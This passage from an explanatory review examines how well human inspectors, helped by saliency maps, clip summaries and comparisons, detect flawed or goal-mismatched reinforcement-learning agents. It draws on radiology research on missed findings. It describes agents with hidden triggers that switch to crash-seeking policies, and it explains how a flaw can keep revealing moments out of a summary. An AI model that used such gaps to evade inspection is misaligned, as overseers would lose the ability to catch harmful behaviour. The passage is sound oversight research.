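The second group makes this study more convincing than the Breakout one. Both groups answered twice and examined 20 frames in between, but only one improved, so the improvement must have come from the images. Before seeing any images, the two groups together made 36 correct picks and 19 wrong ones, which is somewhat better than chance. This suggests that the videos alone helped people identify the flawed agent, although Olson and colleagues write that people could not do so just by watching.

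The generated images were quite inaccurate. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether images made by Olson's method changed what the two Space Invaders agents did. The images led to the intended action in only 18% of cases for the sound agent and 17% for the flawed one. Huber's team suggests that the inaccuracy didn't matter because participants only had to notice that the ship never changed while other objects did, and the method was good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged.

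That makes the 90% figure hard to generalise. It shows that people can spot an object that stays the same across ten images when they have a sound agent to compare with, but not that they would spot a flaw when doing so depends on getting the changes right. Olson's team also adjusted one training setting for the flawed agent so that its images would contain visible changes. A developer who didn't know which agent was flawed couldn't have done that.

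### Flaws that show in ordinary video

Olson and colleagues had trouble finding a flaw that was subtle enough to test. They tried hiding other parts of the game from the agent first:

- When they hid half of the screen, the agent played only in the half it could see.
- When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers.
- When they hid the barriers, its play didn't change, because it had learned during training where they were.
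- When they hid the aliens, they couldn't train an agent that played well.

Anyone watching the first two agents would have seen that something was wrong without any explanation, which is a good reason for inspectors to start with plain video. But the rates of correct picks after the videos, 57% and 63%, are poor estimates of how useful video is in general, because the researchers had already rejected the flaws that video made obvious.

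The agent that couldn't see the barriers might have been the most interesting one to test. It played normally because the barriers were always in the same place, and it would presumably have struggled if they had been moved. But the researchers tested the agent with the hidden ship instead, so we don't know whether participants would have caught the barrier flaw.

### Working out what an agent is trying to do

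Testing whether people can detect a wrong goal is harder than testing whether they can detect a blind spot, because no single object reveals a wrong goal. Researchers usually train several agents on different rewards and ask people what goal each one is pursuing. These agents aren't necessarily flawed, but someone who can't tell an agent that hunts ghosts from one that eats dots would also struggle to notice that an agent had learned the wrong goal.

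*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people with no background in AI could understand an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent attacked one of four objects on a map. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps. A third also saw bars showing the reward or penalty the agent expected from each possible attack, divided into types such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly cities. A fourth saw the game with both the saliency maps and the bars. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

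Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Comparing everyone who saw the reward bars with everyone who didn't showed a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). But at three decision points, people with both explanations were the worst at predicting the agent's choice, and people with neither were the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

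The agent in this study had a flaw that nobody had planted. It predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even in many cases where it was attacking an enemy. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves to explore, and some of them hit friendly units. Its estimates of future reward still reflected those accidents after the random moves had stopped. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no alternative, so the flaw didn't show in its play.

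Eight of the 124 participants mentioned this flaw. All eight were among those who had seen the reward bars, and they made up roughly one in eight of that group. Nobody who had only saliency maps mentioned it, which isn't surprising, because a saliency map shows which objects affect the agent's estimate but not whether the agent expects a reward or a penalty. The researchers hadn't asked anyone to look for flaws, so the other 116 people didn't fail at a task they had been given. Still, this may be the closest any of these experiments came to the real situation, in which nobody knows beforehand that there is a flaw or what it is.

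Huber and colleagues tested the layer-wise relevance maps for Pacman agents with 134 online workers, who watched videos of three agents. One agent had learned from the normal game score, one had received rewards only for eating power pills, and one had received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Some participants saw randomly chosen moments from the games, and others saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects varied situations where the agent's choice matters a lot. Half of each group also saw the relevance maps.

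Participants selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, described the strategy in their own words, and chose which agent of each pair they would want to play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What participants saw | Average score for selecting objects | Better agent chosen |
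|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Compared with random clips, selected clips clearly helped people pick the right objects, with or without saliency maps. They also helped people choose the better agent, but this gain was significant only without maps. Adding maps didn't produce a significant gain on any measure. The gains were close to significant when people chose between agents after random clips (p = 0.062) and when they described strategies after selected clips (p = 0.088). With random clips, people with maps scored only half as well at picking objects as people without them. The researchers tested only for improvements, so it isn't clear whether that drop was real.

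Participants may not have used the maps much. In the groups with maps, fewer than a third of participants' explanations of their answers about strategy mentioned the green highlighting, and they mentioned it even less when explaining their choice between two agents. One participant said that the green area should have been bigger or more prominent. The maps were also weak because they didn't distinguish between actions, so the result counts against these maps in these videos but is only limited evidence about better maps.

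*GANterfactual-RL* used a similar set of three Pacman agents to test counterfactual images. Everyone saw five still frames from each agent. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw images made by Olson's method, and a third also saw images from a new method that changed the agent's action as intended about half the time. Participants earned one point per agent for selecting the object its reward was built around and no wrong ones. The groups averaged 0.8, 1.18 and 1.65 out of three, and the third group scored significantly higher than either of the others.

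That gap may be somewhat inflated. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded anyone who gave nonsensical answers, finished much too quickly or never looked at the counterfactual images. This removed seven people from the group with the new images, two from the group with Olson's and nobody from the group without any. People without counterfactual images couldn't be excluded for ignoring them, so the other two groups may have been left with more diligent participants.

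Understanding the agents better didn't help people choose between them. Huber and colleagues asked participants which agent in each pair would score more points and which would survive longer, and neither group with counterfactual images did better than the group without them. The researchers think this was because the choice also requires a good knowledge of Pacman. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn a lot by eating blue ghosts. An inspector could likewise work out correctly what an agent is trying to do but misjudge whether it's a problem.

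### The 2025 comparison

In the most recent comparison of different explanations on the same task, Towers and colleagues found that saliency maps performed poorly. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 online participants answered 16 questions, four with each type of explanation. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

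| Explanation | What it showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A chart and description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A written description of what the agent would do next | 28.7% |
| SARFA | A saliency map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

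The SARFA results are almost exactly what guessing would produce. If all 100 participants had guessed, about 68 would have got at least one of their four answers right, and about five would have got three or four right. The actual numbers were 67 and five. With the videos of past behaviour, 44 people got three or four right.

But people weren't choosing at random when they looked at the SARFA maps. For each of the four goals, their most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect an agent with a particular goal to pay attention to certain things, and that the network gives weight to different ones. If so, looking at the maps for longer wouldn't necessarily help, and people spent about as long on their wrong answers as on their right ones.

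Accuracy also varied between goals. With the expected rewards, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time but did little better than chance on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs without understanding much else. With the videos, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

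The comparison is a little unfair to SARFA because each map explains one action, and participants had to infer a long-term goal from a single image. An inspector would normally look at many. No group saw the game image without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the maps were useless or actively misleading. Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks. But the best explanations in the study were videos, essentially recordings of the agent playing, and the same participants answered more than half of the questions correctly when they had them, so carelessness can't explain the whole difference.

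### Confidence was no guide to accuracy

Towers and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. Confidence matters because a review team might ask for a second opinion only when an inspector is unsure.

| Confidence | SARFA answers | SARFA correct | Video answers | Video correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 45 | 24.4% | 58 | 60.3% |
| Confident | 143 | 23.8% | 213 | 55.9% |
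| Neutral | 115 | 25.2% | 92 | 48.9% |
| Unconfident | 83 | 16.9% | 32 | 31.2% |
| Very unconfident | 14 | 21.4% | 5 | 80.0% |

With the videos, more confident people were generally more likely to be right, though the 80% in the last row comes from only five answers. With the saliency maps, confidence had very little relation to accuracy. Participants were very confident in 45 answers, and only 11 of those were correct. With the written descriptions of the next action, very confident answers were the least accurate of all, at 20.8%.

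Of the 400 SARFA answers, 188 were confident or very confident. About 143 of these were wrong, which is nearly half of all the wrong answers given with SARFA. A team that rechecked only the answers its inspectors felt unsure about would miss these errors.

People's opinions of the explanations weren't a much better guide. Participants gave the written descriptions 3.50 and the videos 3.56 on a five-point scale for helping them understand the agent's goal, even though the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people who saw counterfactual images made by Olson's method were less satisfied than people who saw no explanation (3.20 against 3.77), although their average score was higher.

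High ratings therefore don't show that an explanation would help anyone find a flaw. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants gave diagrams of cause and effect average ratings of 4.5 or more for helping them understand what the agents were doing. *ReShap* (2026) includes trust ratings and a more objective task, in which people work out an agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain that predicting the next action is still not enough, because an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal and people can struggle to see the overall plan from explanations of individual moves. No newer study seems to compare how well different explanations help people find flaws or identify goals.

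### Why some tasks were easier

In both successes, the hint pixels and the missing ship, the flaw was tied to one visible object. Participants could get the right answer by noticing that a patch of the screen was lit up or that the ship never changed. A goal isn't tied to one object, and two agents with different goals can have nearly the same map, like the mice in the maze. To tell Pacman agents apart, a person has to know how each one responds to a ghost, not just whether it does. Video shows this directly, which probably explains why it did so well in the 2025 comparison.

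Participants also had a lot of help from the questions. In the Space Invaders study, they knew that exactly one agent had a faulty sensor, which made it blind to one of four objects. The Breakout question didn't mention a flaw, but asking which of two agents is more robust suggests that one is less so. Towers and colleagues gave people a list of answers that included losing a life on purpose. An inspector without the list might never think of that, and participants seemed reluctant to choose it even when it was listed. When they saw only a description of the next action, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was the right answer equally often.

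Having a sound agent for comparison makes the task easier too. A standard model from psychology called signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose each agent an inspector looks at arouses some amount of suspicion. The amount varies from agent to agent along a bell curve, and the average is higher for flawed agents than for sound ones. With a pair, the inspector just picks the more suspicious agent. To be right 90% of the time, as in the Space Invaders study, the two averages have to be about 1.81 standard deviations apart. (This is 1.28, the point on a standard bell curve with 90% of cases below it, multiplied by √2 because two agents are varying at once.)

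With a single agent, the inspector needs a cut-off for how suspicious an agent can look before it is judged flawed. If the cut-off is halfway between the averages for sound and flawed agents, each average is 0.91 standard deviations away from it, and the inspector judges about 82% of agents correctly. An inspector who makes errors on 10% of pairs would therefore miss 18% of flawed agents and wrongly flag 18% of sound ones. In the Breakout study, 69% of the students who made a choice with the maps chose correctly, which would correspond to about 64% on single agents. These figures assume that the inspector knows where to put the cut-off, but someone who has never seen a sound agent's map would have little idea.

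Comparison can also mislead people if they prefer the agent with the more sensible-looking map. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) gives examples from robots that learned by copying demonstrations. One policy acted only on the current situation, while two others also used what had happened before. The first policy's maps fitted human intuition better, but the other two coped better when the background changed, even though their maps sometimes highlighted things people would consider trivial. An inspector who picked the most intuitive map would have chosen the least robust policy, though these are only a few examples from one task.

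### The situation nobody has tested

In practice, inspectors rarely get to compare two agents knowing that one is flawed. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers typically make saliency maps for a single trained agent in a few situations. None of the experiments described so far asked people to judge agents one at a time, with most of the agents sound and no hint about what kind of flaw to expect.

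Some studies have partly tested whether people can catch flawed agents. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) had a small group of AI experts and developers look for flaws in one agent that played a strategy game. The agent planned by searching through possible future moves, so people could examine its reasoning step by step. Most of the agents in the studies above have no such plan to examine. In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested a structured review procedure for locating an agent's bugs. The research group later reported that people who followed the procedure found more of the flaws, and that a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. This is encouraging, but the agents in both studies had flaws to find.

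*How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) asked people to rank several deliberately altered agents, a task that goes beyond pairs but still relies on comparison. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to work out why an agent had failed, and those who were shown how the situation would have needed to differ did better. However, they already knew that the agent had failed, and an inspector is supposed to find the problem before that happens.

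*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used the most realistic flaw. The researchers built driving agents that behaved normally until a certain trigger appeared, then switched to a second policy, which in one version tried to crash into other cars. An inspector who never saw the trigger would have had no reason to suspect anything. Eight participants could search for particular kinds of behaviour, and five watched fixed summaries. With only 13 people, the study is far too small to estimate a miss rate.

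These experiments did not ask people to judge sound agents on their own, so they give no estimate of how often inspectors would wrongly report one. When people know that one agent of a pair is flawed, reporting one means clearing the other. In a real review, an inspector could catch every flawed agent simply by reporting every agent, so the rate of wrong reports matters too, especially if flawed agents are rare.

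## Getting the flaw in front of the inspector's eyes

An episode can run to thousands of frames, and an inspector sees only a few of them. The inspector can miss a flaw because none of the chosen clips shows it, or because they were looking at another part of the screen when it appeared. Developers can reduce the first problem by choosing better clips. The second depends on how people search the screen, and the coloured overlay may make it worse.

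### How many clips are enough

Suppose a flaw shows in 1% of an agent's moments, and the inspector watches five random clips. If each clip counts as one draw from those moments, the chance that none of the five shows the flaw is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw in at least one clip, the inspector needs 299 clips, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

| Share of moments that show the flaw | Chance that five clips all miss it | Clips needed for a 95% chance of showing it |
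|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

A quick way to estimate the last column is to divide 3 by the share of moments.

Counting each clip as one draw is probably about right, even though real clips last for many steps, because flawed moments are likely to come in runs. A pedestrian, for example, takes several seconds to cross a road. If the flaw showed for 40 steps in a row, once in every 4,000 steps, five clips of 40 steps would miss it about 90% of the time, which is close to the simple estimate. If the flawed steps were scattered at random instead, the 200 steps in those clips would include at least one of them 87% of the time. If the situation that exposes the flaw never comes up in the recorded episodes, no number of clips from them will show it.

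### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Since nobody will watch 299 clips of every agent, a program has to find the few that are worth watching. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a method that works like the highlight videos sports scouts make of a player. It relies on the agent's action values (Q-values), which are its own estimates of how much future reward each action would bring:

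1. Let the agent play, and at each step subtract its lowest action value from its highest. This gap is the importance of the state: I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).
2. Keep a fixed number of clips, which was five in the experiments. Once there are five, a new state gets in only if its gap is larger than the smallest gap in the collection, and it replaces that clip.
3. Save the steps around each chosen state, so that the viewer can follow what is going on. The experiments used 40 steps per clip, ten of them after the important moment.
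4. Wait 50 steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap, and continue for 50 games.

For example, if Pacman is at a quiet junction and its three moves have values of 120, 115 and 110, the gap is 10. If a ghost is next to it and the values are 120, 90 and −30, the gap is 150, so the method gives the second moment much higher priority.

The five largest gaps may all come from near-identical ghost encounters. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the collection. Suppose the collection has four ghost clips with gaps of at least 120 and one clip of Pacman reaching a power pill, with a gap of 60. In the basic version, a new ghost encounter with a gap of 125 would replace the power pill clip. In HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, it can replace only the ghost clip it most resembles, so the power pill clip stays.

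Amir and Amir tested the basic version of HIGHLIGHTS on 40 people, using three Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning a small bonus if they picked the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. (If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, that would mean they were right 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.) The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

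In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips more clearly, with odds about three times higher. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version only on the hardest pair, agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get eaten.

People judged poorly from the clips of the start of the game, even when comparing the easiest pair, the agents trained on 200 and 2,000 games. The best agent apparently took more risks early on, and people mistook this for bad play. An inspector who simply watches an agent until time runs out could make the same mistake. People also weren't reliably more confident when they had the better clips. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

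In these experiments, people had to recognise skill, and a flawed agent can be skilful. Still, choosing clips well seems to matter. In the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, it helped people more than adding saliency maps did.

### Flaws that the agent's own values hide

HIGHLIGHTS selects states using the agent's own estimate of their importance. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may therefore miss states that people would consider important. The same problem could hide a flaw in a strong agent.

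On an empty road, the driving agent that doesn't respond to pedestrians might assign a value of 10 to keeping its speed and 8 to braking, a gap of 2. It assigns the same values when a pedestrian is in front of the car, so that moment ranks no higher than the empty road. With the pedestrian present, a sound agent might assign −100 to keeping its speed and 8 to braking, and the gap of 108 would put the moment at the top of its summary. The flaw therefore keeps the clip that would reveal it out of the summary. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens with planted flaws.

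*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that choosing moments by the largest value gaps also tends to favor an agent's best performance. It proposes additional criteria to reveal the agent's limitations. Some later studies use the gap between the highest and second-highest values instead of the highest and lowest, so a state with values of 120, 118 and −30 has an importance of 2 instead of 150. But *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses the original formula for its baseline summaries.

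Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help if at least one agent didn't share the flaw. Developers could also list the situations they care about, such as a pedestrian in the road, and include a clip of each regardless of the agent's importance values. A few random clips would also help, because a flaw can't affect which ones are chosen.

### Showing two policies side by side

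Developers who have a second agent for comparison can look for moments when the two would act differently. Amitai and Amir (2021) argue in *I Don't Think So* that highlights made separately for each agent are bad at revealing these differences. Two good agents may rate the same moments as important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents act differently everywhere else.

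The DISAGREEMENTS method lets one agent play and checks at every step which action a second agent would choose. When their choices differ, the second agent plays on from that point for a few steps before returning to the first agent's game. The viewer sees both continuations at once. The method then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each agent leads the game into different situations.

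In a test with 74 people, the agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. One agent was an expert, one had trained for half as long, and one had a limited view of oncoming cars. The limited view is a planted flaw much like those in the inspection experiments, and it cut the agent's average score from 110,000 to 55,000. In all three pairings, people picked the better agent significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS. With HIGHLIGHTS, several thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

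A second test, with 45 people and agents driving on a highway, gave mixed results. DISAGREEMENTS helped significantly in one comparison, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Five clips can easily give a false impression of an agent, whichever method selects them.

The way DISAGREEMENTS ranks clips can also make wrong goals harder to find. It scales each agent's values from 0 to 1, adds the two agents' values for the state where each continuation ends, and ranks clips by the difference between these sums. Suppose the cheese-seeking mouse ends near the cheese and the corner-seeking mouse ends near the corner. Each values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. Both sums are 1.1, so the difference is zero and the clip ranks last, even though the inspector needs it most. Using only the values of an agent that developers trust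 would give a difference of 0.7.

Developers can often compare an agent with its own previous version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could tell if an update had made an agent worse. The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls worth different numbers of points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the program switched to whichever ready-made policy best fitted the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

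One group watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, and another watched them on the board where their scores differed most. When the update was harmful on average across 18 boards, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the first 42.0%. The first group therefore accepted 58% of the harmful updates, even though they had been warned in the instructions that updates could make the agent worse.

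These participants may not have been careless. They were better than the second group at recognising improvements on the board in front of them (89.8% against 77.7%), but an update that improves play on one board can harm it on others. They were also about as satisfied as the second group with what they saw, so their ratings didn't reveal the problem.

The study shows how much the right scene can help but doesn't fully solve the problem of finding that scene. The researchers picked the contrasting boards by calculating both policies' true scores, and a developer who can do that already knows which policy is better. If the score doesn't capture the flaw, the board with the largest score difference may not show it either. Even with the best boards, people accepted 27% of the harmful updates.

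### After the first find

Even with a good clip on the screen, the inspector has to look in the right place, and finding one problem can make the next harder to find. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and called it "satisfaction of search" because they suspected that readers felt satisfied after finding one abnormality and stopped looking. Stopping early explains only part of the effect, so psychologists use the more neutral name "subsequent search misses". *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that these misses can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

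To measure it, researchers in radiology typically use two copies of the same image and add a simulated nodule to one of them. They then check whether people are worse at finding the original abnormality when the nodule is there. In an early test, radiologists spent just as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one, so they hadn't simply stopped. A later study found that they did spend less time, but they also ran into a 30-second limit on more than 80% of trials, which makes the result hard to interpret. In laboratory searches, people rarely stopped immediately after the first find, but those who gave up sooner afterwards missed more. (Rare targets can also make people stop early, for different reasons.)

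Two other explanations have some support. Finding one target may prepare people to see more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 types of target, people missed a second item less often if it resembled the first, and least often if the two were identical. Keeping the first target in mind may also use up attention that people need to find the second. This fits the finding that movement in the display makes the effect worse, which is a concern for anyone inspecting video.

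Despite the name, many of these misses happen after the person has looked at the target. In simple laboratory displays, people had looked at the second target in about half of the misses. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. The size of the effect depends on how researchers calculate it. Four methods applied to the same laboratory data all showed a clear effect, but their estimates ranged from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations.

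An agent can have several flaws too. An inspector who discovers that it relies on hint pixels may then look for other suspicious bright patches and overlook a pedestrian that should be bright but isn't. No study has tested this with agents, but the research on similar targets would predict it.

Highlighting suspicious areas has a poor record in radiology. Adamo and colleagues report that injecting a dye to make these areas stand out increased misses, and that computer marks made no difference in one study. Removing the first target did help in the laboratory. When people saw the same display again without it, they found the remaining target as often as if it had been alone from the start.

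A review team could copy this by showing the clip again with the hint pixels covered, preferably after some other clips. The team should cover them only on the inspector's screen, because covering them in the agent's input too would change how the agent plays.

### Searching through a stack of images

Agent video is in some ways more like a CT scan than a single X-ray, because the viewer can't see much of the picture at any moment. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which 24 radiologists searched stacks of chest CT slices for lung nodules. Some radiologists, called "drillers" by the researchers, kept their eyes on one region and scrolled quickly through the stack. Others, called "scanners", looked all over each slice and scrolled slowly.

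According to Williams and Drew, the drillers covered more of the lung and performed better. They tended to make more recognition errors than scanners, who made more search errors. Drilling may not have caused the better results, because drillers also tended to read more CT scans per week. In a study of abdominal and pelvic scans, drillers had no advantage.

Neither group looked at everything. The researchers estimated that radiologists searched 69% of the lung on average, assuming that a person can take in a circle 5 degrees wide at each glance. Another study assumed 2.6 degrees and put the figure at only 26.7%. By that study's calculation, a thorough search would have taken almost 12 minutes per scan, while the radiologists spent about three.

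Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists in the second study searched only a quarter of the lung, but that quarter contained 75% of the nodules, presumably because the radiologists knew where nodules were likely to be. Someone inspecting an agent knows much less about where to look, since a policy could be relying on anything on the screen.

Scrolling may help because a nodule appears and disappears within a few slices, while a blood vessel continues through many. Radiologists were also about 15% faster and 6% more accurate when they switched between a patient's current and earlier mammograms in the same spot on the screen than when they viewed them side by side.

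Inspectors could try the same techniques by replaying a clip several times and watching a different region each time, or by switching the overlay on and off. They could also easily alternate between two agents' maps of the same frame. All of these techniques require a viewer that can pause and replay, and nobody seems to have tested whether they help inspectors detect flaws.

*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports that simply showing people where they have already looked doesn't help them search, even though searchers often return to the same items before they find a target.

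### Does the overlay misdirect the eyes?

A saliency map draws the inspector's eyes to the coloured areas, which may not be where the flaw is. The closest evidence on how this affects their search comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. *The message matters* describes a typical CAD mark as a salient visual cue laid over the breast tissue, roughly like a saliency map on a game screen.

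When software marks a target correctly, people are more likely to find it. But in a laboratory experiment, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found that people missed unmarked targets more often when the software marked some of the others than when there were no marks.

Radiologists can be affected in the same way. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the radiologists caught (their sensitivity) fell by 32 percentage points. Their fixation rates fell too, which suggests that at least some of the extra misses happened because of where they looked.

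Marks don't have to make readers worse overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues) compared mammogram readings with and without AI support. According to the summary in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), radiologists with AI support were more accurate and looked at lesions for longer, but covered less of the breast. This trade-off is good if the AI marks nearly every cancer but dangerous otherwise.

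Matsumoto and colleagues found the opposite effect on coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. On images where the box was correct, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes. But they took 4.9 seconds longer overall and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes first, so some of the extra time and coverage may have come from being new to the task.

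The experiment also included 12 images with a lesion but no box anywhere. Here the three radiologists reacted very differently:

| | Correct with the boxes switched on | Correct with the boxes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Radiologist 2 seems to have taken a missing box to mean that nothing was wrong. On the images with correct boxes, this reader got 99% right, the best result of the three. So if a review team tests its inspectors only on flaws that the overlay highlights, the top scorer could be the person most likely to miss the flaws it doesn't highlight. The study had only three readers and 12 images, so it can't show how common this is.

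How the comparison with CAD applies to agents depends on the kind of flaw. If an agent relies on hint pixels and the map colours them, the overlay works like a correct CAD mark and should help the inspector find them. If the agent ignores a pedestrian, the map leaves the pedestrian dark, and the inspector is like a radiologist whose software has marked other areas but not the cancer. An accurate map would always cause this problem, because the flaw appears as missing colour.

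This is an inference from medical images, and no published study of agents appears to have tested it. A CAD mark indicates that something may be wrong in that spot, while saliency colour indicates only that the agent responded to it. Inspectors who understand this difference might search the dark areas more carefully. Researchers could test this by making an agent blind to an object, showing people the same clips with and without the overlay, and recording how often they look at the ignored object.

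Until then, showing the plain clip first seems sensible. Matsumoto and colleagues note that radiologists who see the computer's marks only after their own reading can search in their usual way. RSNA, the radiology society that published the mammography study, says Gommers's team is testing whether to show AI information immediately or only on request.

An inspector could first watch the clip without the overlay and list everything a competent player or driver would need to respond to, then switch on the overlay and check each item. The participants in the Space Invaders study did something similar when they checked off objects frame by frame, and most of them found the flawed agent. With a list, the inspector has a reason to look at the pedestrian even though the overlay doesn't highlight it.

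## Looking at the flaw without recognising it

An inspector can look directly at the sign of a flaw without noticing it, which is a recognition error in Kundel's scheme. People are especially prone to this when they are looking for something else.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The same experiment revealed the difference between drillers and scanners. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last of five scans, where it spread over five slices and was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Afterwards, the researchers asked the radiologists increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed.

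Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, although the eye tracker showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them noticed it either.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. The gorilla comes from an earlier experiment in which people counted the passes in a video of a ball game. About half missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

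*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the gorilla experiment with real disease, which radiologists do need to find. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a practice scan and six others. The last scan also contained swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes. Those who missed the mass did about as well at the assigned task, finding 58% of the nodules on average, compared with 60% for the others.

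Another 30 radiologists viewed the same scan online and ticked what they saw on a list of possible findings. Only one missed the breast mass, and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody ticked either finding on a normal scan, so the list didn't make people report more of everything. These were different radiologists using their own screens, but those differences could hardly explain why the miss rate for the mass fell from 66% to 3%.

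Some of the 33 misses were probably search errors. Radiologists who reported the mass had looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, and those who missed it for 0.5 seconds. The second group's times had a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds, so a few long looks probably make up most of that average, and many people may have barely looked at the mass. It was outside the chest wall, where someone searching for lung nodules has little reason to look. The swollen lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, and fewer people missed them.

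Hults and colleagues question whether this was inattentional blindness in the strict sense. Radiologists know that a scan may show other diseases, so they may have kept some attention free for them. That makes the breast mass study more relevant to agent inspection, because inspectors also know that something unexpected could be wrong. This general knowledge wasn't enough for the radiologists to notice the mass reliably.

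Other studies in their review give mixed evidence on how much it helps to know what to look for. In one, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. But in a study of abdominal scans, 37 radiologists were told only that the patients were donating a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly but weren't significantly better at finding abnormalities in it, and they found only 44% of all the abnormalities. Perhaps knowing what the problem looks like helps more than knowing where to look.

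### Why people overlook what they see

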